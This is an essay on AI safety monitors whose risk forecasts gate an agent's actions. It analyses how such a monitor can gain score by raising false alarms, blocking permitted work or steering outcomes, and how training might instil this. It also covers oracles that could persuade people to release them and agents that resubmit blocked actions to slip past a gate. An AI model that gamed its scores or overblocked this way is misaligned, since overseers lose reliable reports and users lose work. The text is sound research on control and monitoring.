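A wrong forecast of an easy event can score better than a correct forecast of a hard one. Boeken (2026), in the talk *Correct Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules in Performative Prediction*, describes this condition as some distributions being easier to forecast than others. The Brier and logarithmic scores both satisfy it.

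To prove the theorem, Boeken and colleagues construct a decision process that penalises correct forecasts. It selects the easy branch only if the forecaster gives the wrong forecast F for that branch, and otherwise selects the hard one. A correct forecaster gets the hard branch and scores S(P₀, P₀). A forecaster that reports F gets the easy branch and scores S(F, P₁). This score is higher even though F, unlike a false alarm, concerns the branch that happens and so loses points for being wrong.

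An ordinary threshold can have the same effect as this perverse process. For the action with a 0.12 risk, the hard branch is blocking, which has a risk of 0.40, and the wrong forecast is 0.10. The loss is 0.24 for the honest report and 0.1060 for the false one, and it would have been 0.1056 for a correct forecast of 0.12 if the gate had let the action run. These losses fall in the order that the theorem requires.

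The theorem shows that no ordinary score of this kind works for every decision process in the class. But a gate need not reward dishonesty about every action. For the migration in the running example, the honest report does as well as any other.

The theorem still applies when the gate is partly random, because it also covers processes where every branch always has some chance of occurring. If the developer executes some blocked actions at random but keeps the plain Brier loss, then for the action with a 0.05 risk and a safe alternative, it would have to execute nearly 90 per cent of blocked actions before an honest report scored better than a report of 0.11. Proposed repairs therefore change the score or the setting as well. *Joint Scoring Rules* (2024), for example, makes forecasters compete.

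### Whether the gains are large enough to matter

The distortion is negligible when forecasts have little influence. Under the Brier loss, the best-scoring forecast's error equals the steepness of the response times the forecast's distance from one half, so it can't exceed half the steepness. If raising a forecast by 10 points changes the harm rate by only 0.2 points, the error is at most 1 point. The limit is lower for the logarithmic score, at less than a quarter of the steepness.

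However, a small absolute error can be a large relative one when the event is rare. Suppose harm is very unlikely, and each point added to the forecast raises its true rate by a tenth of a point. Under the logarithmic score, the forecast that scores best could then be 0.0010 when the true rate is 0.0017, an understatement of about 40 per cent. If a developer's threshold for severe accidents lay between those two numbers, the forecast would fall below it even though the true rate was above it.

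In Oesterheld and colleagues' simulations with the Brier score, errors of more than 5 to 10 per cent were common. They generated 1,000 random linear responses for forecasts over five outcomes. Across the 948 runs that finished, the average distance between the best forecast and the true distribution was 0.10. Forecasts often had a strong influence in these invented worlds, so the figure doesn't indicate what to expect from a real monitor.

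A gate also has a strong influence. At the threshold the response has no finite steepness, so the bounds don't apply there. Softening the gate makes them apply again, but they still aren't very reassuring. One example is the gate whose probability of blocking rises from 0 at a forecast of 0.05 to 1 at 0.35, a range wide enough for retraining to settle at about 0.18. The forecast with the lowest Brier loss is about 0.28, but it produces a true rate of about 0.08, so the best-scoring monitor would overstate the danger more than threefold.

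For an event that either happens or doesn't, a different proper score can make the error as small as the developer likes, provided that the response has a known maximum steepness. Oesterheld and colleagues use a score whose penalty for a given mistake grows exponentially with the forecast. To keep the error below one percentage point when the steepness is 0.5, the score must penalize a mistake near 0.30 about 22,000 times as heavily as the same mistake near 0.10. A model trained on such a score might learn very little about the lower range, and Oesterheld and colleagues prove that any score that limits the error as tightly has a similar imbalance.

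With three or more outcomes, such as no harm, minor harm and severe harm, no proper score can make the error arbitrarily small. With three outcomes, the possible forecasts form a triangle instead of a line, and the triangle always contains paths along which the score for an honest forecast stays the same. A forecaster can move its forecast along such a path and lose almost no score. If this shifts the true probabilities towards a region that scores better, the false forecast scores higher than an honest one.

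The size of the gain in the score is also a poor guide to its practical effect, because a small gain can come from a large change in what the gate blocks. Suppose that out of 1,000 proposed actions, 800 have a risk of 0.01, 150 have a risk of 0.05 and 50 have a risk of 0.30, and that blocking any of them leads to a risk of 0.02. An honest monitor blocks 50 actions and has an average Brier loss of 0.016. The monitor with the lowest expected loss blocks 200 and has an average loss of 0.012. The difference is only 0.004 per action, but the second monitor blocks four times as many actions, including 150 that the developer meant to allow.

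The second monitor also leads to fewer harms, about 12 instead of 16 or 17. A developer who compared the two on live accuracy and safety would prefer the second on both, and would notice its drawback only by measuring how much of the agent's work gets done.

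## Whether a trained monitor acquires the incentive

An ideal monitor raises false alarms whenever they score best. A real monitor is a neural network trained step by step, and it may never learn to raise them. People who say that such a monitor "has an incentive" to steer behaviour can mean any of three things.

- Its score would rise if it steered. This depends only on the scoring rule, the gate and the agent, so it can be true of a monitor that nobody has trained yet.
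- Its training pushes it towards steering, so steering becomes more common as training goes on.
- The trained model chooses its forecasts for their effects. It works out what each possible forecast would lead to and reports the one with the result it prefers.

Each claim can be true while the next is false. The last can also be true when the others are false, because a model might acquire a goal from something other than its score. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* gives the example of language models that learn to imitate human drives from human text.

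Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, draw similar distinctions. They call an incentive present if a behaviour would improve performance, revealed if a learner with enough capacity and experience would learn the behaviour more often than chance, and pursued if the learner behaves that way. A monitor could pursue an incentive in this sense out of habit, without considering the effects of its forecasts.

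### Tracing the path from forecast to score

Whether steering could raise a score depends partly on what affects what. Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, analyse this with causal influence diagrams. These are graphs whose arrows show causal effects and whose nodes include a decision, made by the system under study, and a utility, the quantity it is meant to maximise. For a monitor that gives one forecast, the decision is the forecast, the utility is the score, and the main path is

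forecast → gate's decision → action that runs → data loss → score.

Another arrow goes straight from the forecast to the score, because the score compares the forecast with the outcome.

Everitt and colleagues say that there is an instrumental control incentive on a variable X if, for every optimal policy,

E[U with X as it would be under decision d] ≠ E[U].

Here U is the utility and d is some other decision the system could have made. Only the effect that passes through X changes, so the monitor is still scored on the forecast it actually gave. The best single forecast for the gated migration, just above 0.10, makes the gate block the migration and has an expected loss of about 0.026. If the score used that same forecast but the gate behaved as it would after a forecast of 0.05, the migration would run and the expected loss would be about 0.25. The two losses differ, so there is an incentive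 to control the gate's decision.

Everitt and colleagues prove that a diagram allows such an incentive on X if and only if it contains a directed path from the decision through X to the utility. "Allows" means that some set of numbers consistent with the diagram produces the incentive. The diagram alone can't show how strong the incentive is, or whether a particular system has it.

A monitor can also have an incentive to control the gate without having an incentive to lie. Suppose it gives separate forecasts for the migration, 0.30 if the gate opens and 0.02 if it blocks. The gate blocks, and the expected loss is 0.0196. If the gate had opened, the expected loss would have been 0.21, so the gate's decision affects the score and the monitor has an incentive under the definition. But no false forecast would give it a lower expected loss than the honest one.

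The criterion is more useful for ruling incentives out. In one of Everitt and colleagues' examples, a system recommends posts and earns a reward when users click. Posts influence users' opinions, which influence clicks, so the system may benefit from making users more emotional and easier to predict. Everitt and colleagues suggest rewarding the clicks that a separate model of the user's original preferences would predict, so that changing the user's opinions no longer affects the reward.

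A developer could similarly score the monitor against engineers' assessments of the original action, which don't depend on whether the gate blocked it. The monitor's forecasts would still cause blocks, but those blocks wouldn't improve its score. The forecasts could again influence the score if the engineers saw them before making their assessments.

### Four premises

A monitor will learn to steer from its score only if all of the following are true:

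- Its forecasts affect the outcomes that determine its score.
- Training passes that effect back, so that a forecast gets credit for a result it helped to bring about.
- The model can represent the relevant pattern, at least as a tendency to report higher numbers for certain actions.
- The search finds it, which requires training to try such forecasts and to detect the gain despite the noise.

The need for training to pass the effect back is the easiest to overlook. Most neural networks learn by following a gradient, which measures how the loss would change if the output moved slightly. For a forecast p and a recorded outcome y, the gradient of the Brier loss is 2(p − y). Its average is 2(p − q(p)), where q(p) is the true rate of harm after a forecast of p. That average is zero when the forecast is correct. The calculation treats the outcome as fixed, even if the forecast helped to cause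 it. The full change in expected loss, including the effect on the outcome, is

2(p − q(p)) + q′(p)(1 − 2p).

In *Stop-gradients lead to fixed point predictions*, Treutlein and Hudson describe ordinary training as having a "stop-gradient" in front of the outcome, which means that the gradient is computed as if the outcome were constant. They prove that small enough gradient steps lead to a nearby correct forecast if events respond to the forecast smoothly and less than one for one.

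Because of the stop-gradient, retraining settled at a forecast of 0.20 for the migrations that people check more carefully after a higher forecast, even though 0.275 scores better.

In reinforcement learning, by contrast, the model tries various outputs and becomes more likely to repeat those that received higher rewards. If it tried both of these forecasts often enough, training would favour 0.275. Treutlein and Hudson note that estimating an average score for each forecast and then using the best one also undoes the stop-gradient, as does searching for the training settings that give the lowest total loss.

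A hard gate makes it difficult to tell these processes apart by their results. The ordinary gradient moves a single forecast towards 0.30 when the gate opens and towards 0.02 when it blocks. If the training steps are small, the forecast therefore stays close to the threshold of 0.10. A monitor can thus end up very near the best-scoring forecast even if its training never rewarded it for influencing the gate.

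### Four ways to train a monitor

Suppose the developer trains the monitor in one run on a fixed dataset of outcomes that are already settled, then freezes it. No forecast made during training can change those outcomes, so skewing a forecast only lowers the monitor's score. This is also true of reinforcement learning, because the forecasts have no effect on outcomes that training could reinforce.

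**Periodic retraining on logs.** The forecasts of the monitor's previous version influenced the logged outcomes, but the new version's forecasts can't change them, so training rewards it only for matching them. Retraining can still settle on harmful or overcautious forecasts, as in the radiotherapy and bulk-edit examples, but it doesn't favour a forecast for having made its outcome easier to predict.

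Training only on forecasts that scored well looks innocent but can change this. Suppose an action has a 0.05 risk of harm if executed and 0.02 if blocked. The old version of the monitor usually reports the truth, which lets the action run, but occasionally raises a false alarm, which gets it blocked. The developer trains the new version to imitate only the old forecasts that were followed by no harm, since those scored well. This filter keeps 98 per cent of the false alarms and 95 per cent of the honest forecasts, so the odds of a false alarm grow by about 3 per cent in each round of training and double after about 22 rounds.

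In reinforcement learning on forecasts that the gate used, the forecasts affect the scored outcomes, and training passes that effect back to the monitor. For the same action, a false alarm lowers the expected loss from 0.0475 to 0.0196. Individual losses vary much more than that, so it would take about 290 outcomes of each kind for the gap to reach twice its standard error. A large training run could easily supply them, but only if the monitor sometimes reports more than 0.10 for actions like this, because otherwise there is no false alarm to reinforce.

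**Choosing between versions by live accuracy.** A developer might train several versions on fixed data, try each with the gate, and keep the one with the lowest loss. This selection rewards steering even though no version's own training does. In the earlier example with 1,000 actions, the overcautious monitor's average loss was 0.004 lower. Testing each version on about 6,000 actions would be enough to make that difference twice its standard error.

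This is a weaker kind of search, because picking one of eight versions each month supplies at most three bits of information. That could favour a general habit of forecasting too high, but a complicated strategy would take a long time to build up. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* nonetheless rules out this kind of selection, because its requirement covers the selection of future predictors as well as the training updates.

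### What the model has to represent

A monitor can steer in the simplest way without any concept of itself. It only has to report higher numbers for actions that resemble those where blocking led to a good score. A more selective monitor, which raises a forecast only when doing so would push it over the threshold, needs some information about the gate, which it could infer from rewards or read in a prompt.

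Current language models seem to know little that is specific to themselves. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) asked models to predict their own behaviour across nine evaluations, and their predictions had a correlation of only 0.04 with what they did. Showing them the exact test items raised the correlation to 0.24, but asking about "capable AI agents in general" gave 0.28. These results are stronger evidence against privileged self-knowledge than against steering, which might require only a general understanding of monitors and gates.

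Training can improve a model's narrow predictions about its own behaviour. In *Would this change your answer?* (2026), trained models became much better at predicting whether removing a hint from a prompt would change their answers. No study had yet shown that this kind of training generalises to an entirely new setting.

| How the developer trains the monitor | Forecasts affect scored outcomes? | Training passes the effect back? | Model can represent the pattern? | Search finds it? |
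|---|---|---|---|---|
| One run on a fixed dataset | No | No | Possibly | There is no gain to find |
| Periodic retraining on logs | Yes, through the previous version | No, unless the developer favours old forecasts that scored well | Possibly | Only with such a filter, and slowly |
| Reinforcement learning on forecasts the gate used | Yes | Yes | Probably, for simple overcaution | Likely, given varied forecasts and enough outcomes |
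| Choosing between versions by live accuracy | Yes | Yes, through selection | Only if some version already shows it | Possibly, for simple habits |

### Learners that exploited their influence

Krueger and colleagues ran early experiments on this question with very small learners. They use the term "auto-induced distributional shift" for a change that an algorithm's own behaviour causes in its data. They built simple "unit tests" in which a learner could improve its performance either by doing the intended task well or by changing its future data.

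In the supervised test, a learner repeatedly predicts two random numbers that average zero, and its loss is the squared error. Predicting zero for both minimizes the current expected loss. But predicting more than 0.5 for one number removes the variance of the other at the next step. This adds about 0.25 to the current expected loss and reduces the next step's by 1 if the other number would otherwise have had a variance of 1. A learner fails the test to the extent that it accepts a higher loss now to reduce its loss later.

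The second test resembles a prisoner's dilemma that an agent plays against its own previous action. Defecting adds half a point to the current reward but subtracts one point from the next. An agent that always defects averages −0.5 per round, and one that always cooperates averages 0. Krueger and colleagues set the agent to maximise only its current reward, so it passes if it defects. Cooperating counts as a failure because it means the agent has found a way to influence its future that its designers meant to exclude.

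Ordinary learners passed both tests almost every time. Krueger and colleagues then added meta-learning, in which an outer process adjusts how the learners learn. They mainly used population-based training, which runs many learners in parallel. At regular intervals, it replaces the worst 20 per cent with copies of the best 20 per cent and randomly varies settings such as the learning rate. Learners trained this way often failed, especially in large populations with short intervals between replacements. The measure of performance hadn't changed, but the outer process could select for benefits that arrived too late to influence the inner one.

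But failures also occurred when the interval was a single step, so a longer time horizon can't be the whole explanation. Krueger and colleagues suggest that the outer process also picks up a correlation. An agent that cooperates now probably cooperated a moment ago, so it tends to be receiving the benefits of that earlier cooperation.

They tested this without meta-learning, using Q-learning, which estimates an average reward for each action. An agent with a settled habit mostly cooperates after cooperating, for a reward of 0, or defects after defecting, for a reward of −0.5, so cooperation looks better than it is. In 10 of 30 runs, the agent went on cooperating most of the time. These runs used specially chosen starting conditions, without which the agent always learned to defect. Still, they show that a learner can keep exploiting its influence without looking ahead.

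Krueger and colleagues proposed context swapping as a remedy, which rotates the learners through separate copies of the environment so that when one learner makes a sacrifice, another gets the benefit. Swapping brought failures close to the ordinary learners' level in both tests, although groups of 10 learners with one-step intervals still cooperated up to 20 per cent of the time. All the Q-learning runs passed with swapping.

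Swapping made little difference in a more elaborate simulation of news recommendation, where showing an article increased users' interest in its topic and changed which users came back. Population-based training made the recommender accurate sooner, but it also changed users' interests faster and further. This extra change appeared only with recommenders that were more than 60 per cent accurate. Swapping may have had little effect on it because the copies of the environment drifted apart and needed different recommendations.

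These results apply most directly to choosing monitor versions by live accuracy, since population-based training does much the same thing automatically. Context swapping looks less promising for monitors. It works by redirecting a delayed benefit, but a false alarm changes the outcome that determines its own score, so rotating monitors between customers wouldn't remove the gain from raising one. Rotation might help with slower effects, such as an agent that becomes more predictable after weeks of denials.

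The ordinary learners' success also offers only limited reassurance. The agents in the dilemma passed because they ignored later rewards, which gives no protection when the benefit is immediate.

### Language models trained to forecast

No experiment from 2025 or 2026 seems to have trained a language model on outcomes that its own forecasts changed and then checked whether it had learned to steer those outcomes, though several have come close.

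*LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026), a survey, describes reinforcement learning with rewards based on proper scores. For example, *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* (2025) rewarded a 14-billion-parameter model with its negative Brier loss. The questions came from a prediction market and had already resolved, so the forecasts couldn't affect the answers.

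Han, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *FutureWorld*, trained models to forecast events that hadn't happened yet. Each evening their system gives an agent a batch of questions, typically 500, such as whether the next day's high temperature in Dallas will fall within a certain range. The agent searches the web and gives a probability. The system stores the forecast, looks up the outcome about a day later, computes a reward and updates the model. Three open models became more accurate and better calibrated over successive rounds.

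If a forecast affected its own outcome, this training would pass that effect back to the model. But the system only stores the forecasts and doesn't act on them, and a forecast can't change the weather in Dallas. The effect would exist if a developer connected the same loop to a gate and rewarded the monitor for the outcomes of gated actions. The accuracy gains show that reinforcement learning can extract a useful signal from delayed and noisy outcomes, but not whether it would pick up the gain from a false alarm.

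*Joint Scoring Rules* trained forecasters in a setting where predictions influence decisions, and found that competition between them could produce honest forecasts. But the setting was a toy environment, and the aim was to test a remedy.

Instructions might also lead a model to choose forecasts for their effects. An evaluation prompt in *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025) explains the Brier score to the model and tells it to maximise its score. This is harmless when forecasts can't affect the events they predict. But a monitor given the same instruction and a description of its gate might reason that it should raise a false alarm, even if its training had never rewarded one.

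### The Predict-O-Matic dispute

Abram Demski's short story *The Parable of Predict-O-Matic* (2019) made this worry well known among AI safety researchers. It imagines a general prediction system designed to be as accurate as possible. People act on its forecasts, so stocks rise when it predicts they will, and a search for accurate forecasts may favour those that make themselves true.

Two days later, John_Maxwell (2019) replied in *The Dualist Predict-O-Matic ($100 prize)* that a predictor need not model itself as the cause of anything. A machine-learning model treats data about itself like any other data. Its model of the world may include a forecasting machine without identifying that machine as itself. It also can't use its current forecast as an input, because that forecast doesn't exist yet.

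John_Maxwell compares this with a stock analyst who is about to publish a column calling a company overvalued. The analyst realises that the column would cause a sell-off, which would make its claim false, so he looks for a claim that would still be true after investors had read it. John_Maxwell argues that ordinary prediction doesn't include that extra check.

Evan Hubinger objected in the comments that training favours simple models. If a model's data force it to describe its own forecasting process, storing that description separately from the process would be wasteful. A simpler model would store the two as one, and would then in effect identify itself. John_Maxwell answered that most training data contain nothing about the model or its code, so there may be no separate description to merge with the process.

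Another commenter, Lukas Finnveden, argued that the incentive depends on how the system is trained. If a system's forecasts affect the outcomes that determine its loss, training will favour versions that find self-fulfilling answers, whether or not the designers intended it. Finnveden agreed that a system trained only on data it couldn't affect, then frozen, probably wouldn't behave this way. John_Maxwell replied that training a system on outcomes it can affect sounded more like reinforcement learning and wasn't the design he had in mind. The two sides largely agreed on this point, and their answer matches the table.

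Demski added that self-fulfilling forecasts can emerge without the person or the system aiming for them. If someone often asks the system what they will do and tends to follow its forecasts, their behaviour becomes more regular. The system learns this pattern, and its next forecasts reinforce it.

John_Maxwell's follow-up, *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies Aren’t Always About Self-Awareness*, describes how a predictor could find such answers by inference alone. Suppose it believes that some forecasting machine is always right, and it revises a story about the future until the story is plausible. A story in which the machine makes a false forecast is implausible, so the predictor changes the forecast. But people in the story react to the new forecast and change what happens next. The revisions can stop once the forecast and the events agree. The predictor doesn't need a reward for this, and it doesn't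 need to know that it is the machine in the story. In the comments, John_Maxwell conceded that the process wouldn't necessarily reach agreement.

A capable model could also acquire the incentive more directly, by reading about how people use its forecasts and working out what each forecast would cause. Treutlein and Hudson describe such reasoning as a game between two parts of a model. One part chooses the forecast that best matches the model's current belief, and the other updates the belief to match what that forecast would cause. The game is in equilibrium exactly when the forecast is correct. If the forecasting part moves first and anticipates how the belief will change, it picks the best-scoring forecast, which may be false. Training on historical data doesn't reward anticipating the change in belief, but Treutlein and Hudson caution that in new situations a model may pursue a different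 objective from the one its training encouraged.

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* relies on the distinction between working out a forecast's effects and choosing a forecast because of those effects. An honest predictor may need to forecast the results of its own outputs, just as it would forecast the results of anyone else's actions.

The distinction is harder to maintain when several answers are correct. Bengio and colleagues point out that even a purely predictive system may then be free to choose which self-fulfilling prophecy to give. *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory* (2026) calls this freedom "discretion" and proposes to remove it by having the system report a set of probabilities selected by a fixed mathematical rule.

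The agent that loses its test environment after a forecast above 0.20 is one such case, since a forecast of either 0.05 or 0.40 would prove correct if reported. Suppose a monitor trained entirely on old, fixed data reads about that rule and works out both answers. If it must report one number, honesty doesn't determine which. The choice could depend on an accident of training, the wording of the question, or a goal the model picked up elsewhere.

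## Hiding the forecast, randomising the gate and changing the score

A false alarm can raise a monitor's score because the gate acts on the forecast, and the score then depends on which branch follows. A developer can prevent this by scoring only forecasts that nobody acted on, by giving every action the gate would block some chance of running, or by changing the score so that forecasts on an easily predicted branch no longer score higher. All three methods have drawbacks, which may be extra harm, discarded data or assumptions that are hard to check.

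### Scoring only the answers that nobody reads

In *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) assume a worst case in which an oracle is arbitrarily intelligent, would earn the highest possible reward by escaping its confinement, and has at least one possible answer that would lead people to let it out. With an ordinary reward, it would give that answer.

Their solution is the counterfactual oracle. After the oracle answers, there is a small random chance that nobody will ever see the answer, which they call an erasure event. In that case an automated system records the answer, waits for the outcome and gives the reward. Otherwise the oracle shuts down with a reward of zero, and only then do people read the answer. The reward is

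R = I_E × S(F, o),

where F is the quantity in question, o is the oracle's answer, S is a proper scoring rule, and I_E is 1 if there is an erasure and 0 if there isn't. The expected reward is therefore

P(erasure) × (expected score of o, given an erasure).

The oracle can't change the first factor. In the second factor, F doesn't depend on o, because nobody has read o. This makes it an ordinary forecasting problem, and the best answer is the expected value of F when nobody reads the answer. The oracle gets no reward for persuading people to release it, because they read its answer only after the reward has been fixed at zero.

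Armstrong and O'Rourke tested the idea with a small neural network that forecast the profits of 26 fictional companies. If a forecast stayed hidden, the company earned a fixed amount. If it was public, the company earned 70 per cent of that amount plus 60 per cent of the forecast, so a company that would have earned 6 earned 7.8 after a public forecast of 6. The network learned only from hidden forecasts. Its error fell to zero on those but not on public forecasts, because the network was predicting what companies would earn if nobody knew the forecast. The correct public forecast for the company above would have been 10.5.

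This mismatch is a drawback for someone planning around a company's actual profit, but it helps with warnings. A forecast of 0.30 for the migration is useful because it describes what would happen if nobody acted on it.

### An unread forecast at a gate

A gate needs a default for when it receives no forecast. If the default is to block, the best forecast for the migration is 0.02, the risk after a block, which doesn't help decide whether to run it. The default therefore has to be to run the action, so the gate gives no protection when a forecast is erased.

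Suppose an agent proposes 1,000 actions a day, the gate would block 100 of them, and the developer erases 1 per cent of forecasts. On an average day ten forecasts go unread, nine for actions that would have run anyway and one for an action that the gate would have stopped. The loss of data is larger, because the developer can score only those ten forecasts and has to ignore the outcomes of about 890 other actions that ran. Adding those outcomes to the score would restore the incentive to raise false alarms, since an alarm would usually prevent a hard case from being scored.

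The outcome of an unread forecast must also be measurable. Armstrong and O'Rourke point out that an oracle asked whether a medical treatment will work gives a useful answer only if someone tests the treatment after an erasure. They also warn against asking a second oracle the same question after an erasure, because the first oracle would then predict a world in which people read the second oracle's answer.

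A gate has this problem if a human reviewer steps in whenever a forecast is missing. Suppose the reviewer prevents two-thirds of the data losses that the migration would have caused. The migration's risk is then 0.10 when the forecast is erased, so the best forecast is 0.10 and the gate opens. But when the forecast isn't erased, the reviewer doesn't step in, and the migration runs with its full risk of 0.30.

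Running the action in a sandbox avoids the harm. Since the trial's result doesn't depend on the gate, the developer can also score every forecast instead of 1 per cent of them. But the monitor then learns to predict what happens in the sandbox. If only half of all data losses show up there, the best forecast for an action with a risk of 0.18 is 0.09, and the gate lets the action through. In Zhao and colleagues' experiments, agents also still committed violations after seeing the results of trial runs.

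In *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems*, Holtman (2021) moves the erasure from the real world into the oracle's model of it. The oracle learns this model from its records, then alters it so that the people in it always see a blank screen. It chooses the answer that best predicts events in the altered model and shows that answer to real people, so people can read every answer.

The oracle has to predict how people behave when the screen is blank, but its records contain no blank screens. Holtman interprets the random erasures in the original design as experiments that supply this information. As a substitute, he suggests using past occasions when people received the answer to an unrelated question, from which they would have learned as little about the current question as from a blank screen.

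For a monitor, the altered model would have a gate that never blocks. There may be no records of a newly upgraded agent's bulk edits running without a gate, so the forecast would be only as good as the model's guess. Holtman also assumes that designers can edit the model the oracle plans with. A language-model monitor has no separate planning model to edit, so a developer could only tell it to assume that the gate is open and check whether its forecasts reflect this.

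### Restricting the possible answers

In Armstrong and O'Rourke's other design, the low-bandwidth oracle, people do read the answer, but the oracle has to choose it from a list its designers consider safe. In the extreme case, the list is just "yes" and "no". The designers could also estimate the shortest message capable of doing harm and allow only shorter ones.

The reward must depend on one answer at a time, or the oracle could spread a dangerous message over many harmless-looking answers. Two oracles could also split such a message between them. If messages of up to 5 bits are safe, each oracle could supply half of the 10 bits needed to pick one of 1,024 possible answers, but the combined message might be dangerous. Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore require people to verify the first half before they ask for the second.

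People read the answer, and their reactions can still make it true. The design suits questions whose best answer is the same whether or not anyone hears it, and works worst when announcing an unlikely outcome makes that outcome likely.

A bare gate is already a low-bandwidth channel, since the forecast affects events only by determining whether the action runs, but that single bit is enough for a false alarm. Hiding the forecast and any explanation from the agent does ensure that the forecast acts only through the gate's decision, as Boeken and colleagues' theorem on correct conditional forecasts requires. However, a blocked agent then doesn't learn what was wrong, so it may finish less of its work.

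### Releasing some blocked actions

Instead of hiding forecasts, a developer can let the gate use all of them but execute a few blocked actions anyway. This adapts a method for decision markets from Chen, Kash and colleagues, in *Decision Markets With Good Incentives*. The decision-maker gives every option some chance of being chosen, then divides the score by the probability of the option it took:

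score = (proper score of the forecast for the branch taken) ÷ P(that branch).

Each branch's probability cancels out of the expected score because it appears once as the chance that the branch happens and once as the divisor. The expected score is therefore the sum of the ordinary scores for all branches, as if each had happened, so changing the gate's decision no longer changes it.

If only the executed branch's forecast matters, the developer can leave blocked outcomes unscored. Suppose the action has a 0.05 risk and the gate releases 5 per cent of the actions it marks for blocking. After an honest forecast, the action always runs and the expected loss is 0.0475. After a false forecast of 0.11, the action runs only 5 per cent of the time, but each outcome is given a weight of 20, so the expected loss is 0.0511. The false forecast therefore raises the monitor's expected loss by 0.0036, the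 square of the forecast's error. Without the weights, the expected loss after the false forecast would have been only 0.0026.

Chen, Kash and colleagues (2014), in *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making*, compare this to a teaching assistant who has time to mark only one question on each exam. If every question has some chance of being marked, and the assistant weights the mark by the inverse of that chance, students can't gain by neglecting the questions that are less likely to be marked. In a decision market, giving every option some chance of being chosen is sufficient, and it is also necessary because experts have "no incentive to be accurate on actions that are never tested".

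In theory, honest forecasts earn the monitor its best expected score at any release rate above zero, but low rates make the score very noisy. At a rate of 0.1 per cent, one released action counts 1,000 times. Even at 5 per cent, measuring the monitor's expected loss to the same precision takes about 45 times as many proposed migrations as it would if all of them ran. In a market, experts receive their scores as money, so the decision-maker's largest possible payment grows without limit as the chance of choosing an option approaches zero.

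Chen and colleagues themselves object that people won't keep to such a rule. A manager choosing between two developers would have to risk hiring the slower one, which they call "simply not credible". The rule is easier to enforce in a gate, because the software makes the random draw. But the weights are correct only if the recorded probabilities are correct. If an engineer steps in to stop the most alarming releases, those actions are less likely to run than the records show, and the monitor's score gives too little weight to the most dangerous cases.

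The payments company Stripe has used randomness for a similar purpose. In *Counterfactual evaluation of machine learning models*, Manapat describes how adding randomness to a live system lets a company evaluate a model that blocks fraudulent transactions and gather unbiased data for training the next one.

### What a release rate buys

Random release could correct the outdated forecast of 0.20 that keeps all the bulk edits blocked. Suppose the agent proposes 100 of these edits a day and the developer sets a release rate of 5 per cent. After 20 days the gate has marked 2,000 edits for blocking and released 100 of them. Each released edit gets a weight of 20, so together they represent all 2,000.

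| True risk of the edits | Harms expected in 100 releases | 95% confidence interval for that result | Decision at a threshold of 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 2 | 0.2% to 7% | Allow the edits |
| 20% | 20 | 13% to 29% | Keep blocking them |

If the risk has fallen to 2 per cent, the trial lets through about two harmful edits and allows the developer to end 98 unnecessary blocks a day. If the risk is still 20 per cent, the trial causes about 20 harms and only confirms the monitor's prediction. The developer could reduce that number by ending the trial at the sixth harm, which would usually come after about 30 releases if the risk is 20 per cent. If the risk is 2 per cent, the chance of six harms in 100 releases is less than 2 per cent, so this rule would rarely stop the trial by mistake.

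This may be worthwhile if the developer can restore a damaged record from a backup within minutes. It is unacceptable if a single failure could kill someone, expose private data or destroy something irreplaceable, because no number of avoided blocks makes up for that. Consent also matters, because the people whose records the agent edits may never have agreed to the trial.

Random release also works badly for harms that are severe but rare. To show with 95 per cent confidence that an action's risk is below 1 in 10,000, a developer needs about 30,000 releases without harm. At five releases a day, that would take more than 16 years.

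An agent might also exploit the releases by resubmitting blocked actions. If the gate makes a new random draw each time, an agent that submits the same blocked action 20 times has a 64 per cent chance of getting it through. The gate should therefore make one draw per action and apply it to every resubmission, including those with trivial changes.

### Rewarding good decisions

A developer could also reward the monitor for good outcomes instead of accuracy. *Decision Scoring Rules*, by Oesterheld and Conitzer, describes a firm that asks an expert to recommend an action and predict its outcome, then follows the recommendation. The firm pays the expert in shares of the project, each worth, for example, one dollar per unit of value the firm obtains. An expert who owns shares does best by recommending the action with the highest expected value. If the firm offers shares at a range of prices, the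 expert buys until the price exceeds what they expect a share to be worth, which also reveals the action's expected value.

Suppose that, for a monitor, a harm counts as a loss of 10 units and the delay after a block as a loss of 0.8. If the risk of harm is 0.02 with a block, then blocking and allowing have the same expected loss when the risk without a block is 0.10.

| Risk if executed | Risk if blocked | Expected cost of executing | Expected cost of blocking | Best for costs | Best for the plain Brier loss |
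|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.02 | 3.0 | 1.0 | Block | Block |
| 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.5 | 1.0 | Execute | Block |
| 0.05 | 0.98 | 0.5 | 10.6 | Execute | Block |
| 0.12 | 0.40 | 1.2 | 4.8 | Execute | Execute |

The monitor that minimises losses avoids both false alarms, including the one that makes a late payroll run almost certain. But minimising losses gives it little incentive to report accurate probabilities. Oesterheld and Conitzer prove that a score that always favours the best recommendation can strictly reward honest reporting of the recommended action's expected value, but not of the probabilities of its outcomes. A 0.10 chance of losing 10 and a 0.01 chance of losing 100 have the same expected loss, although a developer might treat them very differently.

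Any extra reward for accuracy favours predictable actions. Suppose the best action has ten equally likely outcomes and a bad action always leads to the same poor outcome. An honest expert would get 0.1 for recommending the best action and 1 for recommending the bad one, using a version of the Brier score where higher is better.

Boeken and colleagues found a partial solution that works when the values of any two actions always differ by more than some amount Δ, on a scale from 0 to 1. The decision-maker can then add an accuracy bonus of at most Δ, which is too small to justify recommending a worse action but still rewards an honest forecast for the chosen one. A gate would often violate this condition, because executing and blocking have nearly equal values for any action close to the threshold. The bonus also leaves the forecast for the other branch unchecked.

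The larger drawback is that the developer must assign a value to every outcome, which *Joint Scoring Rules* describes as often difficult. The method can also fail if outcomes change what the decision-maker values or can report. A monitor rewarded this way also has a stake in the outcome, so it is no longer the disinterested predictor that Bengio and colleagues had in mind.

### Removing the outcome's own uncertainty

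Boeken and colleagues propose subtracting an estimate of the outcome's own uncertainty, q(1 − q), from the Brier loss. This leaves only the squared error, which they call the performative divergence, as the score. An honest forecast then has an expected loss of zero whichever branch happens. For the migrations that people check more carefully after a higher forecast, the forecast that scores best becomes the true one, 0.20, instead of 0.275.

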